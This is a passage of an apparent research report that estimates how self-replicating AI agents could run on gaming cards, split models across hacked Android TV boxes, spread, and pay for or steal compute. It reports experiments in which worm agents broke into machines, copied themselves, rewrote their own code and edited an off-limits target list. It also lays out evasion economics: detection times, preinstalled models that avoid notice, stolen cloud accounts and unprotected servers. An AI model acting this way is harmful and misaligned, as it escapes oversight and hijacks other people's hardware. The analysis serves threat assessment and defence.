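### Fitting a 27-billion-parameter model on a gaming card

Of the models that have completed the whole process from break-in to working copy, Qwen3.6-27B is the smallest. Air and colleagues write that it runs on consumer-grade hardware, but they tested it only on an 80 GB card. The claim rests on an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI of how large a model fits on Nvidia's 32 GB RTX 5090, a gaming card that sells for under $2,500. Epoch AI adds up three things:

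$$\text{memory used} = \text{weights} + \text{working memory for the context} + \text{overhead}$$

The estimate is in GiB, a unit about 7% larger than a GB, so the card's 32 GB become 29.8 GiB. A model quantised to 4 bits takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter once the scale factors are included, which for 27 billion parameters gives

$$27 \times 10^9 \times 0.54 \approx 14.6 \text{ GB} \approx 13.6 \text{ GiB}.$$

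Epoch AI allows 6.6 GiB of working memory for a context of 8,000 tokens, plus 2 GiB for overhead. With the model's weights, the total is 22.2 GiB, which leaves 7.6 GiB to spare. The model would also fit on the previous top gaming card, the 24 GB RTX 4090, with almost no memory left over.

But a context of 8,000 tokens is only about 6,000 words, and an agent that has to read the output of its own commands can fill that in a few steps. At 20,000 tokens, the working memory grows to 15 GiB and the total to 30.6 GiB, slightly more than the card has. On these assumptions, the longest context that fits is between 17,000 and 19,000 tokens. That is probably enough for the Toronto harness, which feeds the model a short selection of facts for each call, but it would be tight for a general-purpose harness that keeps a long record of its commands.

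The assumptions are probably too pessimistic for recent models. For every token in the context, each layer of the model stores two lists of numbers, and the size of these lists depends on the design:

$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{heads stored} \times \text{numbers per head} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

A "head" is one of the parallel units a layer uses to draw information from the context. Older designs store separate lists for every head, while many newer ones let several heads share them. With sharing, a model with 64 layers, 8 stored heads, two lists of 128 numbers per head and one byte per number needs about 131,000 bytes per token. Epoch AI allows more than six times that. At 131,000 bytes per token, the 14.2 GiB left after weights and overhead would hold about 116,000 tokens, which is plenty for an agent. Epoch AI also notes that there are ways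 to shrink the working memory.

Speed is less of a problem. The RTX 5090 can read about 1,800 GB of memory a second, so with 14.6 GB of weights it can generate at most about 123 tokens per second. If the working memory is full, the card has to read that as well, and the maximum drops to about 60. Real software is slower, so 30 tokens per second is a cautious guess. An A100's memory is only slightly faster, at around 2,000 GB a second, and running the same model at 16 bits would give a single agent at most about 37 tokens per second. Quantisation would thus let a gaming card match the data-centre card for one agent at a time.

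At 30 tokens per second, the time an agent needs for each target depends on how much the model writes. If it makes 300 calls per target, similar to the hundreds that the Toronto worm needed, and writes 400 tokens in each, it needs a little over an hour. Some reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, average 20,000 tokens per answer according to Epoch AI. At that length, the same 300 calls would take more than two days. Reading the input for each call adds to both times. Either pace would be enough for an agent that nobody is trying to remove.

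A 27-billion-parameter model fits on a 32 GB gaming card, with a usable context and at a reasonable speed. At 4 bits, the model might succeed less often than it did in Air and colleagues' tests, though how much less is unknown. The card also has little memory left for other agents' requests, so it would be a poor replacement for the large cards that the Toronto worm's other copies depended on. Few households own a card of this class, and the cheaper devices that most of them own are much slower.

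### How far home-sized models trail the leaders

The hardware limit will matter less each year if models for gaming cards keep improving. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on one top gaming card with the best models of any kind, and found that the smaller models reached a given score 6 to 12 months later. The average lag was 6.3 months on a composite index of general ability, a little over 7 months on each of two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months in a ranking based on users' preferences. Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

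In May 2026 Epoch AI reported a shorter lag, with the best open-weight models trailing the best commercial ones by an average of four months since January. But this figure covers open-weight models of any size, including ones with hundreds of billions of parameters that no gaming card can hold.

The same data allow a rough update for home-sized models. Epoch AI scores the company-hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, released in February 2026, at 144.9. At 4 bits, a model of this size fits on a 32 GB card. Among the leading models Epoch AI tracks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 at the end of March 2025, so the lag is about 11 months. This estimate could be off by several months, because the Qwen model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 151 and the leading score has been rising by 14 points a year.

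Public tests may also overstate the ability of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* puts their lag at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate. Both estimates are for open-weight models of any size, and those that fit on a gaming card should be further behind.

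Self-copying doesn't seem to follow these averages. In Air and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released only two months before the study came out. It did twice as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and much worse than Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The comparison is imperfect because the commercial models used a different harness and had to install the much larger 122-billion-parameter model. Still, the results give little reason to assume that a model small enough to run at home will need a year to catch up on this skill.

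The model size needed for a given score has also been falling quickly. Qwen2.5-32B, which copied itself in seven of ten tries in Pan and colleagues' experiments, came out in September 2024 and scores 26 on Epoch AI's composite index. By May 2025, an 8-billion-parameter model made by training a small Qwen model on the output of a larger DeepSeek model scored 42. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 4 GB. The higher score doesn't prove that it could copy itself, particularly given the warning about tuning for tests, but the smallest models in the copying experiments were probably not the smallest that could have copied themselves.

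GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that spread across Anthropic's test network, is too large for any gaming card, and forecasts differ on when a smaller model will match it. In a 2026 conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), the speaker predicted that an equally capable model would fit on a 32 GB card within roughly 18 months, and called this conservative. Anthropic's team expected a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Neither prediction gives much indication of how reliably such a model would break into a defended system.

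### Long runs and defended targets

No experiment so far has lasted longer than the seven days of the Toronto runs, and Pan and colleagues stopped each trial after two hours at most. The Toronto average of 20.4 copies is best read as the number launched. They may not all have been running at the end, because when Guan and colleagues inspected the machines afterwards, they also looked for traces of copies that had started and later stopped.

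A week is too short to reveal slow failures. Suppose each copy has a 2% chance per day of stopping for good because of a restart, a full disk or an error it can't repair. Two or three out of 20 copies would be lost in a week, which is easy to overlook in a growing population. Half would be gone after 34 days, and about 84% after three months. A population that keeps spreading could replace these losses, but a single agent on a home computer would have no other copy to replace it. The real failure rate might be much lower or higher.

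Agents that can change their own software add another uncertainty. Guan and colleagues saw the worm rewrite its own code when an attack or a copy failed, and several times it edited a list of machines that were off-limits to attack. The containment around the experiment held. Over several months, changes like these could repair an agent or break it, and a copy would presumably inherit its parent's changes.

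The lack of defences on the Toronto network probably matters even more. Guan and colleagues say they measured whether the agent can exploit realistic weaknesses, not whether it can find rare weak machines among well-protected ones or survive active monitoring.

The worm would spread much more slowly on a network with fewer weak machines. By the paper's own numbers, it made about 64 attempts and launched 20 copies in an average week, on a network where every machine had a weakness. If only one machine in 20 had one, the same number of attempts would produce about one copy a week. That figure could be higher if the worm gave up sooner on well-protected machines and so made more attempts, but alert defenders would lower it. Either way, the spread would be slow enough for routine maintenance to undo much of it.

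Some tests have used defended or at least realistic systems, but with larger models. Guan and colleagues cite a 2025 assessment by Chen and colleagues in which none of 17 leading models completed an attack against state-of-the-art defences. They also cite ARTEMIS, a system by Lin and colleagues that outperformed nine of ten professional security testers on a large university's live network. ARTEMIS relied on large commercial models and did not try to copy itself. For an equivalent test of an agent that fits on one gaming card, researchers would have to use a network with ordinary defences, let the agent find its own targets, and run the test for months.

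## Running a model on cheap household devices

A gaming card that can hold a 27-billion-parameter model costs over $2,000, while the off-brand Android television boxes that Zhou and Freeman bought for their October 2026 study cost about $55 each. The study divides self-replication into four steps: finding other devices on the network, gaining control of one, getting a model to run on it, and repeating the process from there. Zhou and Freeman tested the steps separately and did not run the whole cycle on real boxes, as the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 points out in *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026).

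### Splitting a model across 15 boxes

Each box had 4 GB of memory, and its operating system needed some of that. The model was a quantised version of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active for each token. At 4 bits per weight it takes up 13 GB, so no single box could hold it in memory.

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result to the next layer, and the output of the last layer determines the next token. This makes a model easy to split across devices. Zhou and Freeman gave each of the 15 boxes its own group of layers, or about 0.9 GB per box at 4 bits per weight. The first box runs its layers and sends the result over the network to the second, and so on to the fifteenth. The whole sequence produces one token and is repeated for each new one.

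The boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, or one token every 2.6 seconds, so each box took about 0.17 seconds to run its layers and pass on the result. Another Chinese account, 差评's *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026), attributes the low speed partly to waiting, since only one box works at a time while the other 14 sit idle. The waiting wastes capacity, but it isn't the main reason each token takes so long, because a single box with enough memory would also have to run all the layers in order and would save only the network time.

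The idle boxes can do useful work while the model processes its input. All the input tokens are available from the start, so the first box can begin on the second token while the second box is still handling the first. The boxes can also overlap their work in this way when the group is answering several separate requests. With every box busy, the group could in principle process 15 times as many tokens, or about 6 per second.

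Boxes in different homes would do worse than boxes on one laboratory network, and 差评 argues that a congested connection or one lost box could disrupt the whole chain. The first problem is fairly mild. If each of the 15 transfers took an extra 50 milliseconds, a token would take 3.3 seconds instead of 2.6, and the speed would fall to 0.30 tokens per second. Lost boxes matter more because every token has to pass through all of them. If each box were reachable 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be reachable at once only 46% of the time:

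$$0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$$

Spare boxes holding the same layers could fill the gaps, at the price of using more devices per copy.

The same arithmetic limits the size of the model an agent can split across devices. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 200 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it would need about 230 boxes at 0.9 GB each. Even if each box were reachable 99% of the time, all of them would be reachable at once only about 10% of the time. 爱范儿 puts the practical ceiling for devices of this kind at roughly 30 billion parameters.

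### What 0.39 tokens per second allows

The 15 boxes can generate about 34,000 tokens a day, or some 25,000 words. At 300 calls per target and 400 tokens generated per call, the same figures as for the gaming card, an agent has to generate 120,000 tokens per target. This takes the card a little over an hour and the boxes about three and a half days. Reading 2,000 tokens of input per call would add more than a day, even with every box busy.

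A model that reasons at length before it answers would be useless at this speed. At 20,000 tokens per answer, 300 calls would take the boxes about six months. An agent on such devices has to keep its answers short and has time for few failed attempts.

The agent would also have little chance of reacting to its own removal, because it needs more than four minutes to write a 100-token command. If someone restarts a box or changes a password, the agent may lose access before it finishes writing.

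### Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware

Getting a model to run on a new device is harder than copying its weights there. The agent has to choose inference software that suits the device's processor, find compatible versions of the software's components, and deal with errors that may be specific to that machine. 爱范儿 calls this the most underestimated of the four steps.

Zhou and Freeman gave Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, access to nine kinds of hardware, ranging from a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia circuit board, to a Mac and a gaming PC with an RTX 4090. They asked it to get another model, Llama-3.1-8B, running on each, and it succeeded on eight. This is the study's best evidence that an agent could adapt to devices its makers had not prepared for, which an ordinary worm with a fixed script cannot do. The test does not show that the 9-billion-parameter model could have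 done the work while running on a television box, or that it could have broken into any of these machines.

Small models often got stuck, repeating an approach that had already failed. Zhou and Freeman therefore replaced each instance of the model after a while with a new one, which received the old one's code, working environment and short notes on what it had tried. They called this mechanism Memento and built it on Pi, an open-source agent framework. The success rate was 45% in the first of six generations and between 61% and 84% in the later ones, which started with this material.

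差评 reports that Anthropic compares this to Lamarckian evolution, the theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. The model's weights never change, so all the improvement comes from files. But a successor inherits a half-finished installation as well as advice, so some of the gain may come from spending longer on the same job. How much an agent benefits depends on how similar its targets are. Notes about one brand of television box should help a lot with the next box of that brand, but much less with a router.

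Zhou and Freeman also let the small model query a frontier model for help, but this made little difference. According to 爱范儿, the small model often failed to identify what to ask. If this holds more generally, small agents gain little from querying commercial models, and the companies that run those models will have few chances to notice them.

### Spreading across a test network

To test spreading, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and placed a worm on one. The worm had to find the others, copy itself over and set up a working model on each. The agent running GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials. 差评 reports 39 successful set-ups out of 40, so the failed trial missed only one device. If each set-up had an independent 97.5% chance of working, all eight would succeed in about 82% of trials, close to the observed four in five.

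Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the models from the study's other two experiments, both failed to spread. One had run on real television boxes, and the other had set up inference on eight kinds of hardware.

The agent again installed Llama-3.1-8B, even when GLM-5.2 was doing the reasoning. GLM-5.2 is far too large for the kind of device the cloud computers were imitating. Each successful trial therefore left eight devices running a model much weaker than the one that installed it, and probably too weak to continue the job. In a real network, this would be closer to a relayed agent than a self-contained one. Defenders could stop the spread by finding and disabling the machines running GLM-5.2, although the small models already installed could go on producing text.

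Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound because they left the devices' debug port open. The Android Debug Bridge, a tool built into Android, lets developers install software and run commands on a device from another computer. It normally asks for authorisation, but the test devices did not require it, so the agent gained control as soon as it found and connected to them. On a device that does require authorisation, the agent would first need to exploit some other weakness, and that extra step can only lower the success rate.

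The test's condition is realistic for a device that already has this port open and unprotected. Owners can turn the debugging function off in the settings, and 爱范儿 recommends doing so on unbranded boxes. The test conditions were also favorable in other ways, since the devices were identical, always on, and not separated by home routers. However, the bound applies to the models and software the researchers used, and a better harness might let a smaller model perform as well.

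### Why doubling would take days

By combining the speed of the real boxes with the amount of computation that the set-up task required, Zhou and Freeman estimated that Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set up inference on one new device. Suppose that every copy keeps making further attempts, that each attempt takes a time $T$ whether or not it works, and that a fraction $p$ of attempts succeed. The population then grows by a factor of $1+p$ in each period, and the doubling time is

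$$T_{\text{double}} = T\,\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+p)}.$$

Using the success rates from the experiment with notes, this gives:

| Success rate per attempt | Doubling time if an attempt takes 28 hours | Doubling time if an attempt takes 51 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.2 days | 4.0 days |
| 61% | 1.7 days | 3.1 days |
| 84% | 1.3 days | 2.4 days |

These figures match the doubling time of days that Zhou and Freeman describe. They are optimistic because they leave out the time needed to find and break into a device, and assume that one new device is enough for one new copy. At 4 bits, Qwen3.5-9B takes up 4.5 GB, which is more than one box can hold. At the same 0.9 GB per box, it needs five boxes. If an agent set them up one after another and each took as long as the first, making a copy would take between 6 and 11 days. Later boxes of the same make should take less time, since the agent can reuse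 the commands that worked.

No test has yet shown that a model could spread across television boxes at any of these rates. Qwen3.5-9B, the model used for the estimate, failed the spreading test even with the debug port open. The estimate therefore describes how fast a future model of similar size but better judgement might spread.

### What two million boxes would amount to

Zhou and Freeman used Kimwolf to judge how large such a population could become. Kimwolf is a botnet, a set of hacked devices that someone controls together without their owners' knowledge. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it infected over two million devices, mostly off-brand Android television boxes. Kimwolf shows that people can hack that many cheap devices without an AI agent.

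If every 15 boxes ran one copy of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, two million would support about 133,000 copies:

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{15} \approx 133{,}000 \quad\text{and}\quad 133{,}000 \times 0.39 \approx 52{,}000 \text{ tokens per second}$$

Zhou and Freeman equate the computing power of two million television boxes with that of about 40 H100s, or 50,000 boxes per H100. At $55 each, the boxes cost $110 million, while 40 H100s at $25,000 to $40,000 each cost $1 million to $1.6 million. The boxes are therefore about 70 to 110 times as expensive for the same computing power, and make sense only for someone who isn't paying for them.

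The comparison implies that each H100 produces about 1,300 tokens per second. An H100 reads roughly 3,350 GB of memory per second, and the model's active weights take up about 2 GB at 4 bits, so a single request could run at up to about 1,700 tokens per second. Data centres get many more tokens per second from each card by answering many requests at once, because one reading of the weights can then serve several of them. The boxes would match fewer than 40 H100s used that way, but they could also answer several requests at once by keeping every part of the chain busy. The figure of 40 is therefore reasonable only as an order of magnitude.

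差评 objects that equal totals do not mean equal ability. Forty H100s with fast connections can run one very large model, whereas two million boxes can run 133,000 copies of a small one, each producing a token every 2.6 seconds. The boxes suit tasks that divide into many independent parts, such as trying to break into large numbers of devices, but not a long chain of reasoning, because adding boxes doesn't make any one copy faster. The total also assumes that every box is switched on and that none is waiting for another that is offline.

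Growing from one copy to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings. If nothing slowed the growth, this would take about five weeks at two days per doubling, or about six months at 11 days. At the slower rate, defenders would have much more time to identify the agent and clean the devices, and internet providers could cut off infected customers in the meantime.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

Models that can complete every step are too large for cheap devices, and those that fit make too many mistakes. To forecast when this gap would close, Zhou and Freeman measured how quickly small models have been improving on Epoch AI's composite index. The rate was 13.7 points a year, and if that trend continues, small models will reach the level of GLM-5.2 at the end of 2026.

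The study was published in mid-October, eleven weeks before the end of the year. At 13.7 points a year, small models gain about 3 points in that time, so the forecast implies that the trend line was only about 3 points short of the target score at publication. The uncertainty in a single model's score can be larger than that, at roughly 5 points either way, and an error of that size would move the date by more than four months. Small models could plausibly have reached this score before the study came out, or they could take until spring 2027.

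The index also measures general ability, while self-replication depends on more specific skills. By one standard, a small model had already replicated itself five months before the forecast. In Air and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-27B, which is within the 30-billion-parameter limit, broke into servers and copied itself, though the tests used a data-centre card.

Qwen3.6-27B would run slowly on cheap household devices because it uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token, nearly seven times as many as Gemma 4 26B-A4B. If speed falls in proportion, 15 television boxes would run it at about 0.06 tokens per second, or 5,000 tokens a day, and would take 24 days to write 120,000 tokens. A replicator on cheap devices therefore needs a model that has few total parameters, uses few of them per token, and is still good at the work. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is the closest candidate so far, but it copied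 itself less often than Qwen3.6-27B.

Smaller models are quickly catching up with somewhat larger ones. Google released Gemma 4 26B-A4B in April 2026 and added a 12-billion-parameter model for laptops with at least 16 GB of memory in June. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop*, reports that the new model performs close to the 26-billion-parameter one on benchmarks. That roughly halves the memory an agent would need for the same general ability. But the larger model failed the spreading test, so a smaller model that only equals it would probably fail too. If the new model uses all its parameters for each token, it would also run about three times slower on the same hardware. To confirm the forecast, someone would have to run the spreading test that GLM-5.2 passed on a new small model, preferably on real boxes.

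### Models that fit on one device

An agent whose model fits on a single device avoids most of the trouble with missing boxes. Saxton's home experiment used a board with 4 GB of memory, the same as one television box. Quantized to 4 bits, the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 was a 768 MB file. It read about 37 tokens per second and wrote about 13, over 30 times faster than the 15 boxes ran their much larger model. It used less than 700 MB of memory while answering.

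The board kept running the lights as normal throughout. Its temperature rose from 54 to 68 °C, but it did not slow down to cool off. Someone who checked only whether the lights worked would have noticed nothing. An agent that kept the processor busy day and night might be easier to spot than Saxton's six prompts.

The model's answers were much less impressive than its speed. Saxton scored six answers out of a total of eight points, and the model earned six. It followed three simple rules and turned "about a third" into 33%, but it wrapped commands in formatting it had been told to leave out and wrote a command for a garage light that didn't exist. The commands were only text and weren't connected to real lights. A harness could strip out the formatting and reject commands for nonexistent devices. Mistakes in a plan would be harder to catch, and an agent making hundreds of calls would run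 into many of them. Saxton also had the 4-billion-parameter version ready, but it needed about 3.6 GB and the board had only 3 GB to spare.

Laptops and desktop PCs are much faster than television boxes. If a laptop has room in memory for all 13 GB of Gemma 4 26B-A4B and its memory delivers 50 GB a second, it can generate up to 25 tokens per second, as much as about 960 television boxes. It may not need that much memory. *turbo-fieldfare*, a program by the developer drumih, runs the same model in about 2 GB of memory on any MacBook with an M-series chip. Most of the weights presumably stay on disk until the program needs them, which is practical because the model uses only a small share of its experts for each token. The amount of memory in a device is therefore not a firm limit on the size of the model it can run, though this approach would work less well on a television box, whose storage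 is usually much slower.

Some PCs also come with a language model preinstalled. The newsletter Import AI (2025) describes an experiment from that year in which malware used the model on the victim's own PC to look for vulnerabilities. The malware worked without outside servers, though the developer had to give it some help. At the time, the technique was limited to powerful workstations and Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows computers with dedicated AI hardware. Most other computers had neither a model nor a chip fast enough to run one.

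An agent that uses a preinstalled model only has to bring its harness and instructions. Defenders therefore cannot detect it by watching for a large file to arrive, and a language model on the disk is no evidence of infection, because the device's manufacturer put it there. They would have to check which program is using the model and what that program does with the answers. However, the agent is limited to the installed model, which is likely to be a small one that the manufacturer chose for everyday tasks.

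## What it costs to keep an agent running

An agent that uses the language model already installed on somebody's PC has no hardware bill, because the PC's owner pays for everything. An agent that needs a larger model has to rent a graphics card, run on one that somebody bought, or take one over. The first two options cost money every month, while taking over a card has ongoing drawbacks that aren't financial.

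### Renting a card

In May 2026, Air and colleagues put the price of renting one A100 at $1 to $2 an hour and two H100s at $5 to $8. A month has about 730 hours, so running their 27-billion-parameter model continuously on the A100 would cost $730 to $1,460 a month, and running their 122-billion-parameter model on the H100s would cost $3,650 to $5,840.

Prices in December 2026 are somewhat higher, at just over $2 an hour for an A100 and about $6 to $9 an hour for two H100s. The table uses rates from *GPU Cloud Pricing*, the price list of Runpod, which rents out GPUs by the second. The last row instead uses Unit Price Index's *Cloud GPU Rental* (2026), a price-comparison page that also covers marketplaces, where the GPUs belong to many different owners.

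| Hardware | Memory | Price per hour | Price per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two H100s | 160 GB | $5.78–8.78 | $4,219–6,409 |
| One A100 | 80 GB | $2.09–2.19 | $1,526–1,599 |
| One RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1.39 | $1,015 |
| One RTX 4090 | 24 GB | $0.89 | $650 |
| One RTX 3090 | 24 GB | $0.50 | $365 |
| One RTX 3090, marketplace | 24 GB | $0.17 | $124 |

The bottom row matters most for a small agent. At 4 bits per weight, Qwen3.6-27B just fits on a 24 GB card. The same comparison page lists a 32 GB card, which would leave more room for context, at $0.22 an hour, or $161 a month. The cheapest rented card that can hold the model costs roughly a tenth as much as an A100. Nobody has shown that the model copies itself as reliably on a card like that.

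An agent that pays the advertised price pays more than most customers. In mid-October the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For two H100s, the difference is over $1,100 a month.

GPU rents can't be counted on to keep falling. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the H100 at $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.79 in July 2025, after which the index barely moved. By 28 November 2026 another measure, in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), was at $2.95 and rising. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that the spot price of the older A100 also rose, by 20% between March and September 2026, while the share of listed A100s that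 were rented out went from 74% to 90%. Ornn, which sells data on GPU prices, puts the price of a five-year A100 rental at 80% of the one-month price, so people renting and leasing GPUs don't seem to expect old cards to become nearly free. If agents get cheaper to run over the next few years, it will probably be because smaller models can do the work.

An agent that can afford GPUs may still be unable to rent them. SemiAnalysis marks on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. Customers could still sign contracts, but those of three months or longer usually required paying about a quarter of the price in advance.

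These budgets all assume an agent that runs continuously. Runpod bills by the second and charges $0.07 per GB a month for basic network storage, so an agent that ran for one hour a day on an A100 would pay about $64 a month for the card and $4 to store 54 GB of weights. Keeping an agent going is therefore cheap if it can do very little. Such an agent would be much weaker, since it would generate only about 108,000 tokens a day at the 30 tokens per second assumed for a single agent on a gaming card.

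### Owning a card

Epoch AI put the price of an RTX 5090 at under $2,500 when it worked out which models would fit on one. But on 15 November 2026 the cheapest one at the American retailer Newegg cost $6,599, more than three times the list price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. Prices of less powerful cards have since risen too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the lowest in-stock prices in ten countries, found that graphics cards cost 35% more than three months earlier.

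Electricity is a smaller item. The average American household paid 17.78 cents per kilowatt-hour in November 2025, as Utility Dive reports from figures of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). This is an average of what utilities took in, since the EIA, as it explains in EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), divides their revenue by the power they sold and does not collect the rates themselves. Nvidia rates the card at 575 watts. Suppose the whole computer draws 700 watts, the parts other than the card cost $1,500, and everything lasts three years:

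$$\frac{6{,}599 + 1{,}500}{36} + 0.7 \times 730 \times 0.1778 \approx 225 + 91 = 316 \text{ dollars a month}$$

The power figure is on the high side, because a card serving one agent spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. On these assumptions, buying becomes cheaper than renting the same card from Runpod after about nine months. At the list price, it would have taken four months.

A person has to receive and install a purchased graphics card, so an agent that runs on one is not strictly self-sustaining, at least at first. The realistic case is someone who runs an agent on a gaming PC they already own. The agent then costs them at most $91 a month in electricity, which is less than any rental in the table. They could keep it going for years as a hobby, whether or not it ever earned anything.

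### Paying by the token, or sharing

A single agent uses little of a rented GPU's capacity. At 30 tokens per second it writes 108,000 tokens an hour, so on an A100 rented at $2.09 an hour, a million tokens cost about $19. Ornn calculates a cost of $0.12 to $0.35 per million tokens for rented hardware that is fully used, and $0.29 to $0.98 under a more ordinary load. Most of the gap arises because a busy server answers many requests at once, while a lone agent pays for the whole GPU. Ornn's figures are also for other models and several kinds of GPU, but those differences can't explain a gap this wide.

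Buying tokens from a company that already runs a model is therefore usually cheaper than renting a GPU. Runpod sells access to IBM's small open-weight model Granite 4.0 H Small at $1 per million tokens. A lone agent that wrote without pause would produce about 79 million tokens a month. If it also read ten tokens for every one it wrote, it would pay about $870 a month, compared with $1,526 to rent the A100. An agent that spent most of its time waiting for replies would save far more, since it would pay only for the tokens it used.

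The company that runs the model can refuse the agent's requests, but if the model is open-weight, the agent can switch to another provider. Ornn cites September 2026 listings on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many model hosts, in which 18 to 22 providers offered the same model. A ban by one provider would do little to stop the agent unless the others heard about it.

Agents can also share a GPU. In the Toronto experiments, about 20 copies of the worm shared two GPUs for a week. Guan and colleagues used their own hardware, but renting two A100s from Runpod for that week would have cost $702, or $34 for each copy launched, a minor expense for a criminal.

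### What the agent would have to earn

In every self-copying experiment, people paid for the machines, so the experiments give no evidence on whether an agent could cover its own costs. Those costs could be small. Four machines like those in Palisade's chain of copies would cost about $25 for the 2 hours and 41 minutes the chain took.

Segerie's 2024 growth model assumed that a GPU cost a dollar an hour and that an agent reliably earned more. That price was optimistic for an H100, which never fell below $3.91 in SemiAnalysis' quarterly index that year, but it is about right for an RTX 4090 today. Even an A100, at $2.09 an hour, costs less than a third of the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. An agent can work around the clock, and if it could find steady work at minimum wage, about seven hours of earnings would cover a full day's rental.

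Finding the work is harder. Let $C$ be the agent's monthly bill, $n$ the number of jobs it attempts in a month, $s$ the share that customers accept and pay for, $v$ the price of a job, and $f$ the share of the price lost to fees and expenses. The agent breaks even when

$$n \, s \, v \, (1-f) = C.$$

In an invented example where a job pays $20, customers accept one attempt in three, and fees take a fifth, each attempt brings in $5.33 on average. The agent would need 23 attempts a month to pay for the $124 marketplace card, 286 for the A100 and 791 for the cheaper pair of H100s. On the A100, it would have more than two and a half hours and about 275,000 tokens for each attempt. Demand would limit it rather than computing power, because it would need more than nine new jobs every day from customers who tolerate work that fails two times out of three.

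A lone agent could not support itself by selling its model's raw output, because it spends about $19 to produce a million tokens that a customer can buy elsewhere for around $1. It would have to sell something more valuable, such as finished programs, successful trades or stolen goods. Even a surplus would not guarantee the exponential growth in Segerie's model. An agent that earned twice its rent could immediately pay for a second copy, since it can rent compute by the second with no commitment. But the second copy would need its own customers, and the two might compete for the same ones.

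Claims that an agent "makes money" can't be compared with these budgets until they are corrected for expenses and human help. An agent that sold $2,000 worth of goods a month and spent $1,500 on stock and fees would have $500 left, enough for a cheap marketplace card but not for an A100. People also often do part of the work, such as opening accounts, passing identity checks, putting up the first money, bringing in customers or delivering goods. Ten hours of such help a month at $20 an hour is worth $200, which is more than the marketplace card costs. Leaving those hours out could make an agent look profitable when it would have run out of money without its helpers.

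### The price of a stolen machine

The owner of a hijacked machine pays for the hardware and power, but the agent can lose the machine at any moment and then needs a replacement.

How much work that takes depends on how long a machine lasts. Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of 10 days for intrusions into companies, from a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant, and compare it with the 30 to 60 minutes that one of their agents needs to make a copy. They conclude that copies would appear faster than people could find and remove them by hand. That follows only if the agent has enough suitable targets, and the condition can be made exact. Let $L$ be the average time a copy survives, $t$ the time one attempt takes, and $p$ the chance that an attempt produces a working copy. Over its lifetime, a copy then produces on average

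$$R = \frac{p\,L}{t}$$

new ones. The population can sustain itself only if $R$ is above 1.

If the risk of removal is the same every day, a median survival time of 10 days means an average of about 14.4 days, or 346 hours. With one attempt an hour, the agent replaces itself on average if one attempt in 346 succeeds. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in a third of its runs against an easy target it had been pointed to. At that rate, $R$ would be about 115, and the agent could sustain itself even if only one in 115 of the servers it tried were equally easy and had a suitable GPU.

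The result depends heavily on how quickly the agent is detected. A worker whose laptop runs a hidden program may notice nothing for weeks, but a company that rents out A100s and has 90% of them in use at any time would probably notice a missing one quickly. If the median time to detection fell to one day, about one server in 12 would have to be suitable, and Air and colleagues think that servers with both a GPU and a usable weakness are rare. Failed break-ins also draw attention, so an agent that tries hundreds of servers may be detected sooner. However, an agent that could try several servers at once would need a smaller share of them to be suitable.

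Under this formula, halving the time to detection reduces $R$ exactly as much as halving the number of vulnerable servers. Lowering $R$ helps defenders even if it stays above 1, because in this simple model a lineage that starts from a single copy dies out by chance with probability $1/R$. At $R = 2$, half of all such outbreaks would end on their own.

An agent can also rent hardware through a stolen cloud account, in which case the account's owner is billed. Two H100s at Runpod's lower rate add $139 a day, which a private customer should notice on the next statement but a large company might not. Once the owner or the provider closes the account, the agent loses every machine on it at once. The calculation above assumes that copies disappear one at a time, so it overstates the prospects of an agent that keeps all its copies on one account.

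Some owners leave a model server reachable from the internet without a password. A relayed agent could send its queries there instead of to a hacked machine. An agent that wrote a million tokens a day and read ten million would steal about $11 worth of capacity a day at $1 per million tokens, which the owner of a busy server could easily mistake for normal traffic. But the agent would not control the server, and would lose access to the model as soon as the owner set a password.

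### What each arrangement leaves on record

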